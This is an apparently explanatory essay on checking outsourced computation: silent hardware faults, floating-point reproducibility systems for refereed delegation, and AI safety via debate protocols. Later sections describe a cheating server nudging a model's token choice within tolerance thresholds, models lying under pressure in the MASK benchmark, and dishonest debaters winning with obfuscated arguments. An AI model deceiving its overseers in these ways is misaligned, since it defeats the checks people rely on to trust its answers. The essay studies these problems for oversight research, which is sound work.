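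Meta's engineers described the best-known case in 2021. Before unpacking each compressed file, a program calculated the file's size, which involved raising a number to a power. On one machine, a single core (one of a chip's processing units) gave 0 instead of 156 for the whole-number part of $1.1^{53}$, although it correctly gave 142 for $1.1^{52}$. When a size came out as zero, the program treated the file as empty and skipped it. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a database lost files as a result.

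Nothing crashed, and no log recorded an error. The engineers eventually reduced the failing calculation to a short test and added it to their routine checks. More machines then failed the test, according to Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021).

A slow circuit would explain why the core got one power wrong and the one before it right. A processor's clock ticks billions of times a second, and each signal has to get through its circuit before the next tick. If a flaw slows one path slightly, the processor can record the old value of a bit instead of the new one. This happens only when an instruction uses that path with numbers that make the delay matter. Some chips leave the factory with such a flaw because the manufacturer's tests missed it, while others develop one with use. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a vendor's finding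 that heavy computation puts electrical stress on the circuits of GPUs, the graphics processors that train most language models, and gradually changes the circuits' resistance.

Whether an error appears can depend on temperature and workload. One processor tested by Wang and colleagues idled at about 45°C and failed one test only above 59°C, well within its normal range. Several days of testing below that temperature produced no errors. On another processor, a core failed only while its neighbours were busy, because the cores shared cooling and the busy ones heated it. On one chip, seven test programs used a faulty instruction, but only two of them failed. Failing programs generally used such instructions far more often than the rest.

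### Why error-correcting memory misses the error

Servers protect their memory with error-correcting code (ECC), which stores a few check bits with each piece of data. If a stored bit later flips, the check bits no longer match. Standard ECC can repair one flipped bit and detect two. But Meta's faulty core produced the 0 before sending it to memory. The memory would have calculated check bits for that 0, so it would have passed the check when it was read back. A Merkle tree has the same limitation, because the hash of a wrong state is still a valid hash.

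Checking a result on the core that produced it can also fail. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021), as quoted in SRE Weekly's *Issue #273*, describes a core at Google that encrypted data wrongly but decrypted its own output perfectly. Any other machine that decrypted the output got gibberish.

### How many processors are faulty

Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported "a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines". They call a core mercurial if it sometimes miscalculates. Meta reported hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. Wang and colleagues suspect that both companies had business reasons for not giving more exact figures.

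A study at Alibaba Cloud gave the first precise rate of these faults, 3.61 faulty processors in every 10,000. Over 32 months, researchers tested more than a million processors in 28 data centres. The chip manufacturer supplied the 633 test programs and confirmed the faults. The rate ranged from 0.082 to 9.29 per 10,000 depending on the chip's design, and newer designs were no better. The true rate is probably higher, since some processors that corrupted data in service had passed every test.

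Alibaba caught 90% of its faulty processors in tests before the machines entered service. GPUs seem to deteriorate more in use. At ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues found only 25% of defective GPUs before deployment, and 40% first failed about a year after deployment. The two companies used different tests, so the difference may partly reflect what the tests could detect.

Meta (2025) reports about one fault per thousand devices, which it attributes to denser circuits in AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips that run AI models). Computer Architecture Today reports about the same rate for ordinary processors, based on disclosures by Meta, Google and Alibaba. This figure is nearly three times the rate Alibaba measured, so it is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

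A large training run will therefore include some faulty chips. Zheng and colleagues cite Meta's figures for a run on 16,000 GPUs, in which hardware failed every 2.78 hours and silent corruption by GPUs caused 1.4% of the failures, or about one case every eight days. Google saw a case every week or two on its own AI chips.

Most of the wrong values look ordinary. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU while it ran 63 small programs. Only 1.01% of the silent errors produced an infinity or a NaN ("not a number", the value for an undefined result), which software can easily detect. On Alibaba's faulty processors, 99.9% of the wrong double-precision results were off by less than 0.02%. A person reading the output could easily miss an error that small, but it changes the hash completely, so a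 referee with one correct server would catch it.

### How one faulty GPU affects a whole training run

Engineers usually train a large language model by keeping several replicas of it on different groups of GPUs. Each replica processes different text and calculates a gradient, which gives how much to change each weight and in which direction. The replicas then average their gradients, and each applies the average.

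Suppose a training run has four replicas, and the correct gradient for some weight is 0.2 on each. A faulty GPU makes one of them 8.2. The average is then 2.2, eleven times the correct value, and all four replicas apply it, including the three that calculated their own gradients correctly. Their weights remain identical, so comparing them afterwards wouldn't reveal the error. The replicas in one training run therefore can't serve as independent servers. A customer who wanted refereed delegation would need two complete runs that never exchange gradients with each other.

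If the faulty GPU produces a NaN instead, the NaN spreads in the same way and can halt the cluster, which alerts the engineers. Meta warns that a wrong gradient of plausible size is harder to find, because training appears to continue normally and the damage may take weeks or months to show.

It is less clear how much damage these errors do. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), which used real defective machines, found that the error in a single update was small compared with the gradient. Small errors can still accumulate, and the weights may drift even while the loss (the measure of the model's prediction error) looks normal. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some errors fade as training continues while others bias later updates, and that the largest initial errors are not necessarily the most harmful. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), the cumulative effect of permanent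 faults on a model's final behaviour is still poorly understood.

One remedy is to watch for suspicious updates and recompute the latest training step when one appears. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that this worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Recomputing would not help if the same GPU repeated the same mistake. Some of the defective GPUs at ByteDance failed every time Zheng and colleagues replayed the computation, while others failed as rarely as once in 100 million replays.

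Rare errors are hard to distinguish from software bugs. ByteDance's engineers once restarted a training run ten times from the same saved state. The loss jumped in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, and then jumped in at least four more, at different steps. They then took the suspect machines offline and found a defective GPU.

### Faults that two servers share

A second server protects well against a defect in one chip. If two servers' processors each had Alibaba's average chance of being faulty, and the faults were independent, both would be faulty in about one pair in 7.7 million. For two processors of Alibaba's least reliable design, it would be one pair in 1.2 million. Even if both were faulty, the referee would accept a wrong value without a dispute only if both processors produced that same value for the same calculation.

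Chips from the same production batch may not fail independently. Wang and colleagues note that companies buy processors in batches, and that a batch or type may be "vulnerable in the same way". Their list of faulty processors includes two of the same design in which the same arctangent instruction was the main suspect. Two others that shared a design had faults in every core and failed on matrix and checksum calculations. The machines that failed Meta's test for the power calculation also suggest that more than one chip had the same weakness.

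None of this establishes how often two chips give the *same* wrong value, and a handful of processors is too few to estimate the correlation reliably. But in the beta-factor model, if just 1% of faults had a common cause that affected both servers' chips, both chips would be faulty together nearly 30 times as often as if faults were independent, though the probability would still be under four in a million.

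Design errors are more serious because every chip of the model has them. In 1994, Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, publicised a division error in Intel's Pentium processor. The Pentium used a lookup table for division, and five of the table's entries were missing. Affected chips calculated 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel offered to replace the chips and took a $475 million charge.

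Servers with affected Pentiums would all report 1.33374, no matter how many there were. A server with a different processor would expose the error, unless the referee also ran on an affected Pentium and rejected the correct answer. Screening for faulty chips would also miss the error if the expected answers came from another chip of the same model.

Two servers may also run on the same physical computer. Cloud companies divide a computer, called a host, into several virtual machines and rent them to different customers. Someone might hire two firms without knowing that both rent from the same cloud, and the firms' virtual machines could end up on the same host. The two servers would then share a processor despite having separate owners, addresses and contracts.

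About half of the faulty processors at Alibaba had one defective core, and the rest had defects that affected every core. Two virtual machines on different cores of a faulty processor would therefore both be exposed about half the time. At Alibaba's average rate of faulty processors, this would affect about one in 5,500 pairs of virtual machines on different cores of the same processor. That is nearly 1,400 times the chance that two separate hosts both have faulty processors. If the virtual machines share a physical core, a defect in that core will usually affect both.

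Two servers on the same faulty chip may still give different answers. Even when every core was defective, some failed thousands of times less often than others. But Wang and colleagues found that, for a given processor and test program, errors tended to flip the same bits each time, so two servers on one faulty chip are more likely to produce matching errors than two servers with unrelated defects. Google had rarely found defects in more than one core. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two findings to their own tests, which they say are better at detecting faults in how cores share data.

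### How an operator who follows every rule loses a dispute

Suppose servers A and B run the 1,048,576-step program used earlier to explain the search, and step 700,000 calculates the whole-number part of $1.1^{53}$. B gets 156. A's processor has the defect that Meta found, so A gets 0. The search ends at step 700,000, the referee also gets 156, and A loses. If A's operator reruns the program on the same machine to see what went wrong, the step will probably produce 0 again, and the operator may conclude that the referee cheated.

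An intermittent fault is even more confusing. When the dispute begins, A has already committed to a wrong final hash, and it must rerun the program to answer the referee's questions. If the fault doesn't recur, A gives the correct hash at every point the referee asks about, and B agrees each time. The search moves to later steps in every round and ends at the last step, where the hash A committed to is wrong. The referee rules against A there, although the error happened almost 350,000 steps earlier.

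A server can compute every state correctly and still lose a dispute because it hashes a state incorrectly. At Alibaba, a storage program kept reporting that customers' data was corrupt when it was fine. After weeks of debugging, engineers found that one processor sometimes miscalculated the checksums, which are short codes used to detect changes in data. Servers in refereed delegation hash their whole state repeatedly, so they are exposed to the same kind of fault.

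The referee cannot tell a faulty processor from a fraudulent operator, so a penalty large enough to deter fraud also falls on operators with bad hardware. Operators can protect themselves by running the program on two machines and comparing the results before committing to an answer, but this doubles the computation. Settling the computation segment by segment would also limit the loss.

The customer still gets the right answer when A fails and B is honest. But if B is cheating, neither server is honest, and the referee may accept a wrong answer.

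The referee's processor may be faulty too. The referee executes only one instruction and a few hundred hashes, so it can easily repeat them on several different machines to guard against such faults.

### Screening and redundant execution

The usual way to find a faulty processor is a known-answer test, which runs a calculation and compares the result with the right answer. Meta (2022) says that a new server or processor typically gets a few hours of testing from its vendor and at best a couple of days from the company that assembles the system.

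*Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022) compares the two systems Meta uses to continue testing after that. Fleetscanner tests machines that are out of service for maintenance and now covers the fleet every 45 to 60 days. Ripple runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days. Data Center Knowledge's *Engineers at Meta Reveal How They Mitigate Hidden CPU Defects at Scale* reported that the short tests could find 70% of the corruption within 15 days and that the rest required longer tests.

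At Alibaba, a full round of tests took 10.55 hours per processor every three months, or 0.488% of its time. Most of that time was unproductive, because 560 of the 633 tests never found a fault in a group of tens of thousands of processors. Wang and colleagues built a system called Farron that gives more time to the tests that have found faults before. It reduced the average round to about an hour and found more of the known errors on the six processors they tried. Farron also slows a processor down when it gets unusually hot, to prevent errors that appear only at high temperatures. In their trial, these slowdowns took less than a second per hour.

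Known-answer tests work less well on GPUs, because many defects appear only with particular operations and data. Zheng and colleagues compared several methods on defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and on training runs in which they had deliberately altered values.

| Method | Defective GPUs found | Deliberate errors found | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-Burn, a stress test | 20% | not tested | run separately |
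| Standard hardware diagnostics | 30% | not tested | run separately |
| Watching the loss and gradient size | 25% | 16–17% | none |
| Checking the optimizer's stored values against limits | 50% | 33% | 1% |
| SDCHunter | 100% | 91% | 3.9% |
| Comparing all intermediate values | 100% | 100% | over 1,000% |

When something looks wrong, ByteDance's own system, SDCHunter, splits the cluster in half, gives both halves the same data, and replays up to 100 training steps from the last saved state. It compares hashes of the values that pass between groups of GPUs, and a mismatch shows which group to remove. Training can resume within an hour, and engineers find the defective GPU afterwards.

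All the percentages in the column for real GPUs fit a sample of 40, which is the number of GPUs that SDCHunter itself had found in production. If those GPUs were the sample, it was certain to score 100%. The 91% score on deliberately introduced errors is a fairer measure, though artificial errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

SDCHunter also depends on an assumption much like that of at least one honest server, which is that at least one replica is healthy during each replay. If two replicas disagree, the system adds a third on spare machines and compares all three. If every replica is corrupted in the same way, the comparison can't reveal the fault, and engineers have to use machines they already know to be good. Zheng and colleagues consider this unlikely because GPU defects at ByteDance have been rare and independent.

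Wang and colleagues think running every program twice is too expensive for general use because so few processors are faulty. A customer of refereed delegation already pays for two full runs, so comparing their results costs nothing extra. The comparison can reveal a faulty processor only if healthy processors produce exactly the same bits, which training software does not normally guarantee. To get identical results, ByteDance had to keep the order of additions and the pattern of communication between GPUs the same throughout its training runs, which changed the time per step by less than 0.01%.

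## Getting honest servers to agree on floating-point results

Honest servers are supposed to pass through identical states, but two healthy GPUs can run the same neural network on the same input and return slightly different numbers. The hashes of their states then differ, and a dispute begins even though neither server has made a mistake.

### Why two correct GPUs disagree

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The 32-bit format, FP32, has 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 ($2^{24}$), but only the even ones just above that. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 lands halfway between two representable numbers, and the usual rounding rule of the IEEE 754 standard returns 16,777,216. The total therefore depends on which addition comes first:

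$$(16{,}777{,}216 + 1) + 1 = 16{,}777{,}216$$

$$16{,}777{,}216 + (1 + 1) = 16{,}777{,}218$$

Floating-point addition is not associative, so the order of additions can change the result. This matters for neural networks because they mostly multiply matrices, and each number in the output matrix can be a sum of thousands of products. A GPU splits the sum among its processing units and then combines the partial sums, and different GPUs split it differently. NVIDIA's tensor cores, circuits built for matrix multiplication, also round intermediate results in undocumented ways that vary between generations, so even the same order of additions can give different bits.

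Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven FP32 matrix multiplications on three models of NVIDIA GPU, using NVIDIA's library. None of the seven gave identical results on all three models. Where two GPUs gave different results, 88% to 99% of the output values differed, though by at most five millionths of the output's scale.

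Language models can magnify such differences. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and if two candidates are nearly tied, rounding can change the choice and all the text that follows. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements in which changes in batch size, GPU count and GPU generation shifted one model's accuracy by up to nine percentage points. Batch size matters because a server processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of additions. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company Thinking Machines found that this effect is the main reason a model's answers vary even when it always picks the most likely token.

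A rounding difference can start a false dispute, and it can also lead the referee to accept a wrong answer. Suppose A is honest and gets 16,777,216 at some step, while B gets 16,777,218 there and cheats later. If the referee's machine also gets 16,777,218, the referee will rule against A at that step and accept B's false final answer.

### Verde fixes the order of operations

Verde (Arun et al.) avoids this problem with RepOps, a library that makes every server add in the same order. In a matrix multiplication, RepOps calculates the entries of the result in parallel, since they don't affect each other, but adds the terms within each entry one after another.

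With rounding differences gone, any mismatch between trainers comes from a real error, which Verde finds in two phases. The first finds the training step where the trainers diverged. Suppose a run has 8,000 steps and each trainer saves 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, both trainers send the referee all 20 hashes, and the first mismatch narrows the dispute to 400 steps. The trainers rerun those steps with 20 new checkpoints, which narrows the dispute to 20 steps, and another round narrows it to one. Each trainer has then repeated about 5% of the training. With 100 checkpoints per round, the figure falls to about 1%, but the checkpoints of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model then take up a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

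In the second phase, the referee searches within that training step, which consists of many operators, such as matrix multiplications. For each operator, the trainers record its type, its connections, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first record on which they differ. If the types or connections differ, it consults the customer's description of the model. If the inputs differ, it checks them against the saved state or against the record of the earlier operator that produced them, which both trainers agree on. The referee has to run the operator itself only if the outputs differ. Running it takes about a hundredth of the computing resources that the whole model needs.

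The fixed order slows GPUs down. On a 40-gigabyte A100 GPU, RepOps increased a one-billion-parameter Llama model's inference time (the time to run the trained model) by 58% and its training time by 67%. On an older T4, the increases were 218% and 374%. The paper's introduction gives an overhead below 30% for large matrix multiplications, but its benchmarks show about 35% on the T4 and 60% to 70% on an RTX 3090. Even so, two trainers with a 67% overhead together do only 3.3 times the work of one ordinary run, whereas a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself.

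The first version of RepOps supported only FP32, although developers now usually train at lower precision to save time and memory. It also required hardware that follows IEEE 754. Each trainer could use only one GPU, which ruled out training any large model.

### Later systems for exact agreement

Some of the same researchers have since extended RepOps to many GPUs. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 48 H100 GPUs for about four weeks, mostly using 8-bit integers in its matrix multiplications. Anyone can replay a single training step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple GPU or a CPU and get the same bits. To make this possible, they also fixed the order in which GPUs combine their gradients, and calculated each random number from a seed and that number's position in the sequence.

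Training took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as with ordinary PyTorch, the standard training software. Hashing the state added about six seconds to each step, which otherwise took about 22 seconds on the full cluster. At 16-bit precision on one eight-GPU machine, RepOps was 12 times slower than PyTorch. The Verde paper compared FP32 with FP32, so the overheads it reports are lower than most customers would see.

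Fixing the order of additions isn't enough at very low precision, because AMD's and NVIDIA's chips round intermediate results differently. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao et al., 2026) makes the order irrelevant. It uses MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which blocks of 32 numbers share a scale. The products in a sum are then whole multiples of a common unit. If their absolute values add up to less than $2^{24}$ units, FP32 can hold every partial sum exactly, so nothing gets rounded and every order gives the same total. In training on web text, 24 bits were enough for 99.2% of the results.

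CertiSum checks this condition with a quick upper bound and uses exact arithmetic to recalculate any result that fails. For operations that usually fail, it skips the check and uses exact arithmetic from the start. The sum of 16,777,216, 1 and 1, for example, would fail the check, and CertiSum would then return 16,777,218 whatever order the numbers are added in.

Rhyner and colleagues used CertiSum to train an eight-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, and the weights matched bit for bit. With the vendors' own software, the losses already differed at the first step, by a median of 0.75% and at most 13% on web text. For the larger inputs tested on AMD GPUs, CertiSum made training steps 12% to 61% slower than the same 4-bit training without exact sums.

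Reproducible inference is further along on a single type of GPU. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used inference programs, offer routines whose results don't depend on the batch. Thinking Machines' original version gave identical output in 1,000 runs but slowed inference by about 62%, which SGLang's developers cut to 34%. These routines can still give different results on different types of GPU. Cooper and colleagues' own system, ReproFuse, makes the results of a model's linear layers, which do most of the calculation, identical across three generations of NVIDIA GPU, but it leaves attention and several other operations unchanged. According to *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), NVIDIA doesn't guarantee identical results across GPU generations for any routine in its neural-network library.

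### TAO accepts small differences

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) allows honest servers' results to differ slightly. One server runs the model with ordinary GPU routines and commits to the result, which becomes final unless someone challenges it within a set time. TAO's required settings slow Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, by only 0.3%.

TAO has two ways of deciding how much difference to allow. The first is a theoretical limit on rounding error. If $s$ is the true sum of $n$ numbers and $\hat{s}$ is the computed one, then

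$$|\hat{s}-s| \le \frac{(n-1)u}{1-(n-1)u}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i|,$$

where $u=2^{-24}$ for FP32. For 16,777,216, 1 and 1, the limit is just over 2, so both totals pass. But if the referee's own run gives 16,777,218, then 16,777,220 also passes, although no order of additions produces it. This worst-case bound assumes that every rounding error pushes the sum in the same direction. Yao and colleagues therefore prefer a probabilistic bound, which grows with the square root of $n-1$ and is about 16 times tighter for a sum of 4,000 numbers. It holds with at least 99.93% confidence if rounding errors are independent and average zero.

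The second way is to measure how much honest GPUs differ. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of NVIDIA GPU, and compared the outputs of every operator. To set the thresholds, they took the largest value at each percentile of the differences and tripled it. For language models, these empirical thresholds are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical bounds.

A challenger reruns the model and opens a dispute if its results differ from the server's by more than the empirical thresholds. The server splits the model into parts and commits to the values that pass between them. The challenger recalculates the parts and picks the first whose output is too far off. They repeat this on the chosen part until one operator remains, which takes 13 rounds for Qwen3-8B if they split it in two each time. Over all the rounds, the challenger does between about half and all of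 the computation of one more run.

If the operator's output is outside the theoretical bound, the server loses. If it is inside the bound but still looks wrong, a committee reruns the operator and votes on whether the output meets the empirical thresholds. One honest challenger can therefore defeat a large error, but defeating a smaller one requires a committee with an honest majority.

Yao and colleagues tested whether a cheating server could change a model's answer by adding small errors at many operators while staying within the limits. Each figure in the table is the highest success rate for any group of target answers.

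| Limit on each operator | BERT-large (text classifier) | ResNet-152 (image classifier) | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |
| Probabilistic bound | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Empirical thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The empirical thresholds also caused no false disputes in 1,000 honest runs, and the attacks still failed when Yao and colleagues made the thresholds three times looser.

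The zero for Qwen3-8B offers only limited reassurance because few of the attacks targeted a close runner-up. Yao and colleagues ranked the possible next tokens by how far they trailed the model's choice, divided them into fifths and drew a target at random from each. Even the nearest fifth contains thousands of tokens. With the looser thresholds, failed attacks on targets from that fifth still narrowed the gap between the target's score and the chosen token's by 2.05 on average. A token that leads by 2.05 is nearly eight times as likely as the other. If an attacker can achieve the same shift when the two scores start closer together, they could often change the token without exceeding the thresholds. Yao and colleagues suggest that servers commit in advance to a rule for breaking near-ties, which would limit such attacks.

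The thresholds also need recalibrating for new GPUs and software, since an honest server with a new chip might exceed them. Only one server normally runs the model, so someone has to choose to check its output. Yao and colleagues propose random audits and fines. If a cheating server has a 5% chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed 20 times what the server saves by cheating.

### The conflict with independence

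Requiring exact agreement pushes every server towards the same library. A team that wrote its own version of RepOps would have to reproduce every rounding, including inaccurate ones. If adding in the specified order gives 16,777,216, a server that returns the true total of 16,777,218 loses the dispute. Donaghy and colleagues say their approach adopts the behaviour of the least capable machine. For example, Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so RepOps makes all other processors do the same. Donaghy and colleagues also call RepOps proprietary, which makes it harder for outsiders to write a compatible version. Most servers would probably run RepOps itself and share any bug in it.

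CertiSum's approach could ease this conflict. It defines the result mathematically, as the exact sum rounded once, so two teams could implement it with different code and a different order of additions. They would still have to agree on how to convert numbers to four bits and how to calculate everything else, such as exponentials. In Rhyner and colleagues' tests, both vendors' GPUs ran CertiSum, so the tests did not show whether independently written software would match.

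TAO allows servers to use different software, but its thresholds are based on how much GPUs' results differ from each other, which may not be how much they differ from the correct results. All four GPUs in the calibration came from NVIDIA and ran PyTorch. A bug in the shared software that shifted all their outputs equally would not widen the thresholds. A server with correct software from another supplier could then exceed the thresholds, and a committee that used NVIDIA's software would vote against it.

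A customer could combine the two methods by using RepOps to settle disputes and occasionally rerunning a few training steps with an unrelated library. A difference much larger than normal rounding error would suggest a bug in one of the libraries, even if every RepOps server agreed. Someone would still have to work out which library was wrong, and the check would miss a bug whose effects were as small as rounding errors.

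## What counts as an honest prover when the prover is an AI model

If two servers run the same language model with RepOps and at least one is honest, the customer learns exactly how the agreed model answers the agreed prompt, but not whether the answer is true. The judge of a debate wants to know which answer is true, so an honest debater has to do more than run its program faithfully. Researchers use "honest" in at least four senses, and a prover can be honest in one sense but dishonest in another.

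### One wrong answer and four meanings of honesty

In an invented example, someone asks a model how many prime numbers there are up to 100. The correct answer is 25, but the model mistakes 91 (7 × 13) for a prime and answers 26.

In refereed delegation, a server is honest if it faithfully runs the agreed weights on the agreed input. By that standard, the server that returned 26 is honest, and one that returned 25 would not be.

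Honesty can also mean sincerity, which is saying what the model believes. The answer 26 is sincere because the model believes 91 is prime. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) instead defines honesty as correctness, which makes the same answer dishonest.

In theorems about debate, honest play means following the strategy prescribed for the honest side. For this question, an honest debater gives the true count for the whole range and for any disputed part of it, which a model that mistakes 91 for a prime cannot do.

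Small changes to the example separate the meanings further.

| What happens | Faithful execution | Sincerity | Correctness | Honest play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model mistakes 91 for a prime and answers 26 | yes | yes | no | no |
| The model knows that 91 is 7 × 13 but answers 26 under pressure from its instructions | yes | no | no | no |
| The model has memorised the answer 25 but counts 91 as a prime when asked about part of the range | yes | yes | yes | no |
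| The operator secretly runs a better model, which answers 25 and can defend every part of the count | no | yes | yes | yes |

Tests of real models also separate sincerity from correctness. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and that models with high scores on truthfulness tests often lied under pressure. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the benchmark has more than 1,500 examples. It elicits what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief when, for instance, a prompt encourages it to tell a user something false. Training that stopped all such lying would not change the sincere answer of 26.

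### The 2018 theorem

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the basic game. Two AI debaters each state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. For their theorem, they replaced the human with a procedure $H$ that runs in polynomial time. If Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no", then "yes" wins under perfect play when

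$$\exists x_0\ \forall x_1\ \exists x_2 \cdots\ H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1,$$

where $q$ is the question and the $x_i$ are the debaters' statements. In words, Alice has an opening statement, and an answer to anything Bob might reply, that leads $H$ to accept. If the formula is false, Bob can always lead $H$ to reject. With polynomially many statements, a suitable $H$ can settle any problem in PSPACE. One debater who plays perfectly for the right answer is enough, whatever the other does.

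One example is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100 and 15 up to 50, which leaves 11 in the upper half. Bob knows the upper half has only 10, so he challenges it. Alice then claims 21 up to 75, which leaves five between 76 and 100, where Bob counts four. After a few more rounds they reach 91, which Alice counted as prime, and the judge finds that it is divisible by 7. The judge has done some addition and subtraction and tested one number. If Bob also believed 91 was prime, he would have nothing to challenge, and the judge would accept the wrong total of 26.

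The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. To play honestly on numbers of up to 200 bits, Bob would have to count the primes in enormous ranges, which takes about $2^{100}$ steps with the best method that Irving and colleagues cite. The theorem also assumes that the judge applies $H$ without error. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy, and say that debate between real models with human judges depends on whether it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which only experiments can show.

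### Honest debaters with limited computing power

If honest play requires unlimited computing power, a dishonest debater might win because the honest one can't do the necessary computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

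"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions but has no known formula. The main theorems about checking a single untrusted prover fail when a computation can consult an arbitrary black box, but using two competing provers avoids this problem. In the simplest protocol, prover A writes out a computation of $T$ steps, some of which require a human judgement. Prover B names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. A is honest if it carries out every step correctly, and B is honest if it finds a wrong step whenever there is one. Honest play takes time proportional to $T \log T$, and the judge needs the same number of human judgements however long the computation is.

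People don't always agree, so a second protocol has A predict how they would judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. A leaves out one study and estimates a 75% chance that a human would find a clear flaw in it. If B objects, human raters examine the question, and A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

Small errors in many such estimates could add up, so the theorem requires that if no judgement's probability shifts by more than $\delta$, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most $K\delta$. The "constant" number of human judgements grows with $K^2$ and is large even when $K=1$. In that case, the published protocol takes about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement, because it has to check A's estimate to within a sixth of a percentage point. The proof was not written to minimise this number.

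Honest play in this protocol can also conflict with correctness. If three quarters of raters would wrongly see a flaw in a sound study, an honest A must say 75%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still work when the judge answers some questions wrongly. Their theorems require A to write out the whole argument, and they cover only arguments that people could check in full, given enough time.

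### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In recursive debate, the debaters avoid writing everything out by splitting a claim into smaller ones and pursuing only one of them, as in the dispute over 91. But a dishonest debater can then make an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument with a flaw that neither side can find.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example credited to Beth Barnes. Let $x$ be the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. Both debaters know from a quick test that $x$ is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors. Alice nevertheless claims that $x$ is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and $x$ into ten intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor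 $x$ to find out which.

If Bob picks an interval at random, Alice divides it into ten again. If only one subclaim in ten is false each time, Bob has a one-in-a-million chance of following the flaw through six rounds. If a debater who cannot point to a flaw loses, Alice will almost certainly win with a claim that both know to be false. The trick fails with 91 only because its factor 7 is easy to find. Obfuscated arguments also arose unplanned in earlier debate experiments.

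An honest server in refereed delegation never has this difficulty, because it has run the same program as its opponent and can compare their states at any point. Bob's quick test has no steps that correspond to Alice's intervals, so he has nothing to compare with her claims.

### Prover-estimator debate

In the 2025 protocol, the debater who made the argument is responsible for locating errors. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that subclaim.

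In each round, Alice gains points if Bob's new probabilities are inconsistent with his previous one in the direction she named, and loses points if they are inconsistent in the other direction. A human judges the last subclaim.

Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides a flaw among ten more subclaims, his next error is at most one point. Alice therefore earns very little, without Bob having to find the flaw.

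An honest Bob therefore does not need to know the truth. He needs probabilities that Alice cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every Alice there is such a Bob, and that his computation is a circuit of size

$$O\!\left(\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}\right)$$

that can consult Alice's own strategy at each step. Here $q$ is the number of subclaims per round, $n$ the length of the question, $d$ the number of rounds and $\eta$ the permitted error in the payoff. The factor $2^{3q}$ is 512 for three subclaims but more than a billion for ten, so Alice can make only a few at a time.

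An honest Alice answers the question and every subclaim correctly, and pursues the subclaim on which Bob is furthest from the truth. If her argument is stable, she wins on average against any Bob, however powerful. An argument is $\rho$-stable if the conclusion has at most a $\rho\epsilon$ probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an $\epsilon$ probability of being wrong.

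For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the question is whether a majority do. Overturning the majority means changing a quarter of the favourable studies, so $\rho$ is 4. If an argument has ten subclaims and fails when any one fails, $\rho$ is 10.

Stability also affects how many debates it takes to train the models. With ten subclaims and six rounds, it would take about a million debates to catch one flaw if Bob challenged subclaims at random. The new protocol needs on the order of $\rho^6$ debates for a useful training signal, or about 4,000 if $\rho$ is 4. For an argument that needs all ten subclaims, the protocol again needs about a million debates.

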